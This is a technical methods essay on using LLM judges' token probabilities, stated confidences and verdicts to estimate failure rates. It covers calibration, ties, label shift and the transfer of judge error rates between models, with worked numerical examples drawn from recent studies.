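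If the judge rates on a scale, the evaluator can average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. A judge that assigns probabilities of 10% to a 3, 70% to a 4 and 20% to a 5 would write "4", but its expected rating is 4.1. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) ask for a rating out of 100, because responses of different quality often get the same rating out of 5. They then take the expected value and convert it back to a 5-point scale.

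Some evaluators ask the judge to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Others run the judge many times and use the share of runs that return "failure" as the score. With ten runs, this score can take only eleven values, and its standard error for each output can be up to 16 percentage points.

### Scores near 0 and 1

In Gulati and Wunder's six tests (three models on two sets of maths problems), between 68% and 96% of the token probabilities were at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. Their exact values still carried a lot of information. For Qwen2.5 on school-level problems, 95.5% of the probabilities were that close to 0 or 1, but the area under the ROC curve was 0.873 for the probability and 0.582 for the judge's yes/no verdict.

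Much of that gap comes from the judge's own cut-off. Yes/no verdicts with an area of 0.582 have a J of only 0.16. If the scores followed two normal curves of equal width with an area of 0.873, the best cut-off would have a J of about 0.58. Evaluators who choose their own cut-off on the probability should therefore recover much of the difference.

Good scores should also crowd near 0 when failures are rare. If the judge in the running example reported the calibrated probability η itself, 67% of its scores would be below 0.02, even though S is smooth. Crowded scores still rank the outputs unless they are exactly tied, and exact ties were much rarer than close scores in Gulati and Wunder's data. The largest group of identical scores contained 17 to 173 answers, out of about 1,300 to 4,900.

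### Ties and round numbers

Stated confidences have far more ties. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models roughly 3,100 questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 for 42% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were correct.

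When models rated their confidence in their own answers, a scale from 0 to 20 worked better than 0 to 100 for all of them. On a measure where 1 means that the confidence captures all the information the model uses to answer, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. A judge rating someone else's answers might use the scale differently.

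When many outputs get the same score, the choice of cut-off can matter very little or a lot, depending on where the tied scores are. The rate from Wan and colleagues' 0–10 judge barely changed with the cut-off because its scores clustered at the two ends. But if a judge gave 42% of outputs a score of exactly 95, moving the cut-off from 94 to 95 would change the flagged share by 42 percentage points.

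*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether a judge's expected rating can separate responses that have the same most likely rating. Four AI judges rated pairs of responses from 1 to 9, and their ratings were compared with people's preferences. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's most likely rating was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B's in 35%. In those tied pairs, the expected rating favoured the response people preferred 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a 99-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely ratings still tied in 20% of pairs. Across all the tests, the expected rating was more accurate than the most likely one in 92 of 120 cases.

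### What the interface returns

Commercial interfaces usually return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, but this hardly matters for yes/no answers if the list is long enough. When Gulati and Wunder kept only the top 20 tokens, the area under the ROC curve changed by less than 0.0001, and at most 7 of 4,883 answers had neither a "yes" nor a "no" token in the list.

Access to token probabilities is getting worse. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave probabilities for 20 tokens with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for only 5 with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and only in some configurations. Google provided probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and Anthropic has never provided them for Claude. A rating out of 100 is more vulnerable to these limits, because an expected rating computed from five tokens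 leaves out every other rating to which the judge gave some probability. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) rescaled the probabilities of "0" and "1" to classify moral values in text, but could not apply the method to DeepSeek-V3 because the model's official interface did not fully support it.

The formula can also hide the fact that a judge was not about to give a verdict. If a judge's next words would have been "Let's compare", the "yes" and "no" tokens might have a combined probability of 1%, and the score would be a ratio of two tiny numbers. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested this with five small open models that compared pairs of responses. The prompt asked for exactly one character, but on one benchmark three Qwen3 judges started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On 924 such pairs, swapping the order of the responses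 changed which response won 89.7% of the time when the verdict was read from the first token anyway, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its answer. The first-token verdict nearly always favored whichever response came first.

This error changed accuracy by less than a point in seven of ten tests, because the judges were close to guessing on those pairs with or without it. A judge that rates one output at a time has no first position to favour, but it could still have a default answer. The evaluator can check for this by recording the combined probability of "yes" and "no" for each output and letting the judge write a full answer when that probability is low. A similar shortcut let Villuri and colleagues avoid 85.5% of the written answers.

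### Reasoning before the verdict

Many evaluators have the judge explain its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The reasoning usually settles the answer, so the verdict token's probability is close to 0 or 1. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how widely the judge's probability spread over the possible ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o rated single responses, the average standard deviation was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Removing the reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's expected rating from 72.7% to 79.3%, but GPT-4o's only from 87.4% to 88.0%.

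*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. When a model reasoned and answered repeatedly in the same conversation, the probability it gave its answer rose to nearly 1 after the first round. In a separate test, reasoning that mentioned the predicted answer more often tended to produce higher confidence, even when the answer was wrong.

Repeating the whole process can restore a graded score, because the judge's reasoning may lead to different verdicts in different runs. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) averages 64 independent calls per solution for its GPT-OSS judges. But repeated runs share the judge's mistakes. Zhang and Martinez found that ten votes carried about as much information as one or two independent ones. If ten votes carry as much information as two independent ones, the correlation between votes is 0.44, and 64 votes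 carry only as much as 2.2 independent ones. A few runs are therefore enough to learn whether a judge's verdict on an output varies, and after that, money is better spent on labels.

Averaging doesn't help much when every run gives the same high score. The GPT-OSS judges in that study used most of the 1-to-10 scale, but two Qwen3 judges gave scores heavily concentrated near 10.

### Stated confidence in recent proprietary models

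For models that don't return token probabilities, the evaluator has to use stated confidence or repeated runs. Hsiao tested whether a better prompt makes stated confidence more useful, with up to 18 models and three human-labelled datasets. In a single call, each model answered True or False and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, guided by a rubric. The improved prompt also warned the model that it had been overconfident and asked it to argue for both answers before deciding.

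The table shows the newer models' results on 2,700 examples, in which they had to decide whether a source supported a claim. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency.

| Model | Calibration error, rubric only | Calibration error, improved prompt | Change in balanced accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 7.6% | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% | +0.6 |
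| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% | −0.3 |

Five older models also became better calibrated, but their balanced accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 points. The newer models kept their accuracy, though their average calibration error with the improved prompt was higher, at 7.9% compared with 6.7% for the older ones. The warning produced most of the improvement, and arguing both sides mainly widened the range of scores.

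Hsiao also compared stated confidence with expected ratings computed from token probabilities, checking both against expert ratings of summaries. This was possible for only four GPT models. Stated confidence agreed more closely with the experts in each successive GPT generation, while agreement for the expected ratings fluctuated. On the two newer models, stated confidence was also less affected by how subjective the task was. The comparison measured how well each method ranked summaries, so it doesn't show which would give a more accurate failure rate.

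The average of even the improved scores can be wrong by as much as their calibration error. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that error is 3.3 percentage points, more than half of a 5% failure rate, so the evaluator still needs labels to correct the average.

Hsiao's measure of spread also needs careful interpretation. It is 100% when scores are evenly distributed over the scale, and the improved prompt raised it for every model. But a perfect judge would use only 0 and 1, so with ten bins and equal numbers of each answer, its spread would be 45%, lower than any model's in the test. Precision depends on how much η varies between outputs, and a warning about overconfidence can spread the scores out without adding any information.

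In Hsiao's data, for the newer models with the improved prompt, the best cut-off on the stated confidence gave almost the same balanced accuracy as the model's own True/False answer, so the verdict is already close to the highest-J cut-off. The confidence can still help when failures are rare, because the evaluator can use it to set a stricter cut-off.

### Signals inside the judge

A judge may also have information that appears in neither its verdict nor its score. In *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), a panel of judges had to say whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. The benchmark label for the claim that face masks cause hypoxia was "conflicting", but the panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. When two judges were later asked separately whether the evidence was two-sided, they recognised the conflict in about two thirds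 of the claims where they had made this mistake.

Gulati and Wunder tried to read such information directly. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the judge's internal activations at the point where it gives its verdict, using answers known to be right or wrong. They then compared the probe with the token probability from the same pass. If a person reviewed only the 5% of answers that looked worst, choosing them with the probe would catch between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than choosing them with the token probability, with a median of 7.4. The probe also had a larger area under the ROC curve in five of the six tests, by 0.03 to 0.17. In the sixth, Qwen2.5 on school-level problems, the difference was within the noise.

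The probe has two drawbacks for estimating a failure rate. It was trained on about 7,000 labelled answers per test, and a random sample of that size would by itself estimate a 5% failure rate with a standard error of 0.26 percentage points. It also transferred badly. When Gulati and Wunder trained it on one set of maths problems and used it on the other, with some changes to how the model ran, its area fell by 0.04 to 0.27, and the plain token probability did better in five of six cases.

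### Collapsing the running example

To see how bunching affects the standard error, suppose the judge in the running example reports only which interval S falls into. The table shows the standard errors with 10,000 outputs, first when f1 and f0 are known and then for the regression estimator with 500 random labels.

| Values the judge uses | Split at S = | Share of label variance explained | Standard error, distributions known (points) | Standard error, 500 random labels (points) |
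|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 14% | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Two | 2 | 24% | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Three | 0 and 1 | 14% | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Three | 1.5 and 2.5 | 29% | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Five | 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Full score | none | 33% | 0.38 | 0.81 |

Merging values never makes the estimate more precise, and how much precision is lost depends on which outputs the judge merges. Three values split at 0 and 1 are no better than two split at 1, because the extra value only divides outputs that almost never fail. Three values split at 1.5 and 2.5 are nearly as good as five.

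If a judge's scores take only two values, every cut-off between them gives the same verdicts, so the scores add no information. The judge's output then fixes the cut-off, and the evaluator can't correct a bad one. With five values, the evaluator can choose among four cut-offs, which give standard errors from 0.44 to 1.05 points, and can get a slightly lower standard error by using all five values.

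Real scores often fall between these cases. Suppose the judge reports one value for every S below 1.7, another for every S above 2.4, and S itself in between. About 95% of outputs then have one of two scores. If the distributions are known, any cut-off between 1.7 and 2.4 gives a standard error of 0.44 to 0.46 points, while keeping the scores in that range gives 0.40. Those scores help because the 5% of outputs that have them include 27% of the failures. With 500 random labels, keeping them only reduces the standard error from 0.85 to 0.83 points.

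This gain has a general limit. If η rises with the score and a share p of outputs lies between two piles, the best cut-off loses at most p/4 in explained variance, because each of those outputs has an η within one half of the nearer pile's. For p = 5%, that is 0.0125. If half the outputs fail, the total label variance is 0.25 and the loss is at most 5% of it. If 5% fail, the total is 0.0475 and the loss could be as much as 26%. So when most scores fall in two piles, the score adds little to the best cut-off if failures are common, but may add more if they are rare.

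### Preparing scores before estimating

The usual first step with token probabilities is to convert each probability p to its log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 look almost identical, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) models the log-odds of several judges as a sum of effects, so a judge's general lean towards one answer shifts all its scores by a constant. In the running example, the log-odds of η are a straight line in S, so a two-parameter curve fits them exactly. The evaluator should keep all the decimals the interface returns, and cap probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite. The conversion doesn't affect isotonic regression, which uses only the order of the scores, but it can matter a lot for PPI++, which fits a straight line.

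Stated confidences need binning instead. Each common value, such as 90, 95 or 100, can be its own bin, and the evaluator can merge rare values with their neighbours until every bin contains several labelled outputs. The share of failures in each bin then estimates η. Bins with equal numbers of outputs don't work well because outputs with the same score can't be split between bins.

Normal mixture models are a poor choice when many scores are identical, because one of the normal curves can shrink onto a single repeated score.

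Before choosing a method, the evaluator should plot the labelled scores of failures and non-failures separately, on the log-odds scale if the scores are probabilities. If both classes have the same two values, a yes/no verdict loses no information. If failures are spread over a range where non-failures become rarer, the score is worth keeping. The plot also shows whether a proposed cut-off falls on a value that many outputs share, and whether some failures receive the judge's safest scores, which would break the assumption behind isotonic regression. With only 25 labelled failures the plot will be rough, but a cluster of ten, or 40% of them, should be easy to see.

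## What must stay the same between labelled and new data

The precision figures so far assume that what the evaluator learned from the labelled outputs also holds for the target outputs. That is true when people label a random sample of the target set. But labels are expensive, and developers often want to reuse labels from an earlier model or another set of prompts. Each method then requires a different property to be the same in the labelled and target outputs.

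| Method | What must carry over |
|---|---|
| Corrected verdicts | Sensitivity and false-positive rate at one cut-off |
| Score distributions | All of f1 and f0 |
| Averaged probabilities | η(s), unless people label some outputs from each new target set |

If f1 and f0 stay the same, so do the error rates at every cut-off. The error rates at a single cut-off can stay the same even when f1 and f0 change, because the curves can change shape on either side of the cut-off without any outputs crossing it. Vaz and colleagues point out that the outputs themselves may also change. A new model can write about different subjects, as long as its failures get the same spread of scores as the labelled failures, and its other outputs the same spread as the labelled non-failures.

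Label shift means the failure rate changes while f1 and f0 stay the same. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), researchers have mostly tested prevalence methods under this kind of shift, where error rates measured on the labelled data are good estimates of those on the new data.

### Why η moves with the failure rate

Under label shift, η can't stay the same. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an output with score s is a failure:

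η(s) / [1 − η(s)] = q/(1 − q) × f1(s)/f0(s)

The ratio f1/f0 doesn't depend on the failure rate, but the odds q/(1 − q) do. In the running example, the ratio at a score of 2 is 7.4. With q at 5%, the odds are 1:19 and η is 0.28. With q at 1%, the odds are 1:99 and η is only 0.07. An evaluator who fits the curve on a model with the 5% failure rate and applies it to one with the 1% rate therefore overestimates η at that score by a factor of four. Tasche gives the formula for the curve in the two-normal model, where the failure rate affects only the intercept. Lowering q from 5% to 1% shifts the whole curve to the right, so the score at which η reaches 50% moves from 2.47 to 3.30.

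The effect on the estimated rate has a simple form. Let p be the failure rate in the labelled set and R² the share of label variance that the score explains there. Averaging the fitted curve over the target set gives

average = p + R² · (q − p)

With R² = 0.33, a labelled rate of 5% and a target rate of 1%, the average is 3.7%, so the estimate moves only a third of the way from the labelled rate to the target rate.

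Suppose instead that the evaluator switches to prompts that produce twice as many scores above 2, but η, the chance of failure at each score, stays the same. The true rate rises to 7.4%, and averaging η gives that figure. The Rogan–Gladen correction at a cut-off of 2 gives 14.8%, because f1 and f0 have both changed. When the failure rate changes and the judge is imperfect, η, f1 and f0 can't all stay the same, so the evaluator has to decide whether a constant η or constant f1 and f0 is more likely. Label shift, in which f1 and f0 stay the same, fits a model that fails less often but in the same ways. A constant η may be a better fit for a new mix of easy and borderline prompts.

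### The shift test in Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan tested label shift on their pairs of chatbot answers, where answer A won about 51% of the time. They changed the share of wins in the labelled set and left the test set alone. The calibrated scores underestimated the win rate by 14 percentage points when 30% of the labelled pairs were wins, and overestimated it by 14 points when 70% were. The Rogan–Gladen correction had an average bias below 0.7 points throughout.

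The formula above roughly explains the 14 points. The mismatches were about 21 and 19 points, so the formula gives about 14 if the judge's score explains between a quarter and a third of the label variance. That is below the 41% ceiling implied by the judge's J.

Calibrated scores quickly lose their advantage as the labelled and target failure rates diverge. Without a mismatch, their typical error was 0.9 points, against 3.2 for corrected verdicts. Their bias grows by about 0.7 points for each point of mismatch, so a difference of four or five points makes the two methods equally accurate. When failures are rare, the rates can't differ by many points, but a small difference can still matter. In the running example, the drop from 5% to 1% gives calibrated scores a bias of 2.7 points, while corrected verdicts with 100 labelled failures and 400 labelled non-failures have a standard error of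 about 1.6.

The test favors the correction because it changes only the share of wins, leaving f1 and f0 unchanged. It doesn't show that verdicts work better than scores. Maximum likelihood on the full scores relies on the same f1 and f0 and should have passed too, but Landesberg and Narayan didn't include it.

### The audit

Their audit tests for the opposite risk, that the judge's errors depend on which system wrote the answers. They fitted the calibration curve to answers from one system, Llama 3.3 70B, and applied it to four others. For each, they tested whether the average residual, the reference score minus the predicted score, was zero. The curve passed for the same model with a different random seed, for the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and for the original model with a new system prompt. It failed for a system instructed to be unhelpful, overrating its answers by 31 points on a 100-point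 scale. Landesberg and Narayan recommend reporting no absolute value for a system that fails the test.

The three passes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the systems that passed all had an average quality of around 0.75, so η would have stayed about the same under label shift too. The only system with a very different average quality failed.

The claim that the ranking survived is also unclear. Landesberg and Narayan give the unhelpful system a corrected value of about 0.48. Adding back the bias of 0.31 gives an uncorrected value of about 0.79, which would be higher than the others. If 0.48 is the uncorrected value, the ranking holds and the true value is about 0.17.

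In a separate test on code, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own outputs by 6.5 points, which is more than the failure rate in the running example.

### Error rates that differ between models

A judge's scores can also shift when the failure rate doesn't. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite outputs as bullet points, news or stories, and then had people label the new versions. Their labels matched the original ones 99% to 100% of the time, but one of the styles raised the false-positive rate of LLaMA Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, by 6 percentage points. Bullet points slightly improved every judge. In the running example, an unnoticed rise of 6 points at a cut-off of 1 would raise the corrected failure rate from 5% to about 13%.

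*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from research on attacks against AI systems. A rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Measured attack success also falls as the judged model's answers get longer, plausibly because the judge's error rates depend on length. The paper recommends reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system it judges.

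Antibody tests had a similar problem. Patrone and Kearsley (2025) note in *Inequalities for Optimization of Classification Algorithms* that the accuracy of many tests developed in 2020, when few people had been infected, changed notably as infections spread.

Fiedler measured what happens when an evaluator reuses one model's labels for another. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and a judge decided from each model's reasoning whether it led to the right answer. The judge's error rates were estimated from labels on Qwen's answers only. On biology, the judge Mistral Large marked 1.2% of Qwen's correct answers as wrong, but 25.4% of Gemma's. Gemma's true failure rate was 23.4%, but correcting with Qwen's error rates gave 75.6%. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. After the correction it appeared 33 points less accurate, with a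 95% interval from 19 to 49, which was a larger error than using the raw verdicts, where it appeared 13 points less accurate.

Fiedler derives the bias from reuse. In terms of failures, when model A is corrected with model B's error rates, it is

bias = [q · (difference in sensitivity) + (1 − q) · (difference in false-positive rate)] / J

Here q is A's failure rate, each difference is A's value minus B's, and J is the value for B. For Gemma on biology, the formula accounts for about 46 points of the 52-point error. Noise in the labelled set could explain the rest. When failures are rare, the difference in false-positive rates gets nearly all the weight.

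Fiedler suggests comparing J between the models before sharing labels, and treating a clear difference as a warning. The difference was clear on biology. On maths, the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still turned a near tie (0.3 points) into an 8.9-point deficit for Gemma, with an interval that excluded zero.

An example from Chouldechova and colleagues shows that equal values of J can mislead. Two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it flags 46% of the first system's outputs and 60% of the second's. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a false-positive rate of 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second, so J is 0.60 for both. Correcting the second system's flag rate with the first system's error rates gives an estimated attack success rate of 73% instead of 50%. The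 evaluator should therefore compare both sensitivity and false-positive rate across the systems, which requires labels from each and reduces the labelling saved.

A regression estimator also needs the judge's error rates to stay the same between labelled and new data. Fiedler proves that if PPI++ takes its labels from another model, the only weight λ that removes the bias is 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* lists the transfer of error rates between datasets as future work.

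### Is one cut-off sturdier than a whole distribution?

Correcting the yes/no verdicts requires only two numbers to stay the same, the rate of yes verdicts in each class, while modelling the full score requires two whole curves, f1 and f0, to stay the same. This suggests that the verdict-based estimate should stay accurate under changes that bias the full-score estimate. The table tests this on the running example. Each row changes the target set in one way but keeps the true failure rate at 5%. The entries are the corrected failure rates, in per cent, that an evaluator would get with unlimited data and the old f1 and f0. The full-score column averages η over the target set, then solves for the failure rate using η's old average in each class.

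| Change in the target set | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Failures average 1.5 instead of 2 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Non-failures average 0.1 instead of 0 | 12.9 | 8.5 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| 4% of non-failures score like failures | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

A loose cut-off works better when failures become subtler, and a strict one works better when harmless outputs start to score a little higher. No cut-off handles both changes well. In this example, the full score does about as well as a cut-off of 2, so the yes/no verdict is no more robust than the score. The cut-off with the highest J, t = 1, does worse than the full score when harmless scores rise.

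A cut-off helps when scores move without crossing it. Suppose a judge often gives a confidence of 95, and an update changes those scores to 100. A histogram with separate bins for 95 and 100 would no longer fit, but verdicts at a cut-off of 80 wouldn't change. With a cut-off between 95 and 100, the verdicts on all those outputs would flip. The safest cut-off is where few scores fall, provided that it isn't too far from the one that gives the most precise estimate.

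### Checks that need no new labels

With scores, the evaluator can test the carry-over assumption by repeating the Rogan–Gladen correction at several cut-offs. If the assumption holds, they should all give the same failure rate, apart from noise. In the second and third rows of the table, the corrected rate falls steadily as the cut-off rises. A very high rate at the loosest cut-offs suggests that f0 has changed, since most of the outputs flagged at those cut-offs are non-failures.

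Noise seriously limits this comparison. With 100 labelled failures and 400 labelled non-failures, the gap between the corrected rates at cut-offs of 1 and 2 has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so neither gap in the table (0.9 and 2.3 points) would be distinguishable from noise. Ten times as many labels would reduce the standard error to about 1 point, enough to detect the 2.3-point gap but not the 0.9-point one.

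Vaz and colleagues turn the same idea into a formal test using the whole score distribution. They find the mixture of labelled failures and non-failures whose scores come closest to the target scores, and measure the remaining gap. They then simulate many datasets in which the assumption holds. If the simulated gap is rarely at least as large as the observed one, f1 or f0 has probably changed.

One of their simulations uses the same two normal curves as the running example, with 20% failures in the labelled set and 60% in the target. The test usually detected when the average score of the target's non-failures had moved away from 0. But it lost its power when that average had moved to 2, because the non-failures' scores then had the same distribution as the failures' scores, so a mixture of 100% failures fit the target perfectly.

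The last row of the table shows a milder change that the checks also miss. If 4% of the non-failures now score like failures, perhaps because the new model gives more harmless answers about alarming subjects, every cut-off gives an estimate of 8.8% and the histogram still fits. Both checks miss any change that a mixture of the old curves can reproduce.

A simpler check is to compare the target scores directly with the labelled scores. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) shows that under label shift, the distribution of the classifier's outputs changes if and only if the class shares change. But this test assumes label shift, and a difference could also mean that the judge scores the new model's answers differently.

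Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that no method can guarantee calibrated probabilities on a new target without labels from it. For example, every output in two target sets could get the same score, even though a quarter of the outputs are correct in one set and three quarters in the other. An evaluator without labels would see identical data and have to give the same estimate for both, so the estimate would be off by at least 25 percentage points for one of them.

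### A small fresh sample

Afrin and Shihab also measured how much a few new labels help. They tested thirteen judges, most of them small open models, on eight tasks ranging from maths to summarisation. They fitted a calibration curve on one task, applied it to another, and measured the change in the Brier score, where lower is better. The uncorrected probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.414 across the 448 main transfers.

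| Method | Average change in Brier score | Share of transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter curve from the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| The same curve, adjusted by EM for label shift | +0.023 | 49% |
| One-parameter curve from 16 new labels | −0.171 | 9% |

The EM adjustment helped on data that Afrin and Shihab constructed to have pure label shift, so natural changes of task evidently involve more than a new failure rate. However, moving from maths to summarisation is a much bigger change than moving between two versions of one model, and the Brier score measures individual predictions rather than an overall rate. The difference in accuracy between the old and new tasks was also a poor predictor of the harm from the two-parameter curve. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and only 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers.

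The natural way to use fresh labels for a failure rate is to run the audit's residual test on them, and Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system. That is easily enough to detect a bias of 31 points, but much less useful when failures are rare. In the running example, the average residual has a standard error of 2.5 points with 50 labels and 1.3 with 200. Even with 200 labels, the test would miss a bias of 2.5 points about half the time, and a bias of that size is half the true failure rate.

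Positive residuals at some scores can cancel negative ones at others. This doesn't bias the current estimate of the overall rate, but it can bias the next one if the mix of scores changes. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals in ten score bands, but 200 labels at a 5% failure rate contain about ten failures, an average of one per band.

The evaluator can also use the average residual to correct the estimate. Landesberg and Narayan advise against this by default because it corrects only the mean, but that is enough for a failure rate, which is itself a mean. In the running example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.3 points, compared with 1.5 points for the share of failures among the 200 fresh labels alone.

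Vaz and colleagues keep the old labels in use by taking a weighted average of the inversion estimate, which relies on them, and the share of failures among the fresh labels. The estimate with the smaller expected error gets more weight. In their tests, 10 to 50 fresh labels were often enough to improve the estimate. In the running example, the standard error is 1.6 points for the corrected verdict at t = 2 and 1.5 for the 200 fresh labels, which gives about 1.1 for the weighted average. The weights ignore any bias from a change in f1 or f0, so the evaluator should compare the two estimates before combining them. A gap of more than about 4.5 points would be hard to explain by chance, and it would then be better to use the fresh labels alone.
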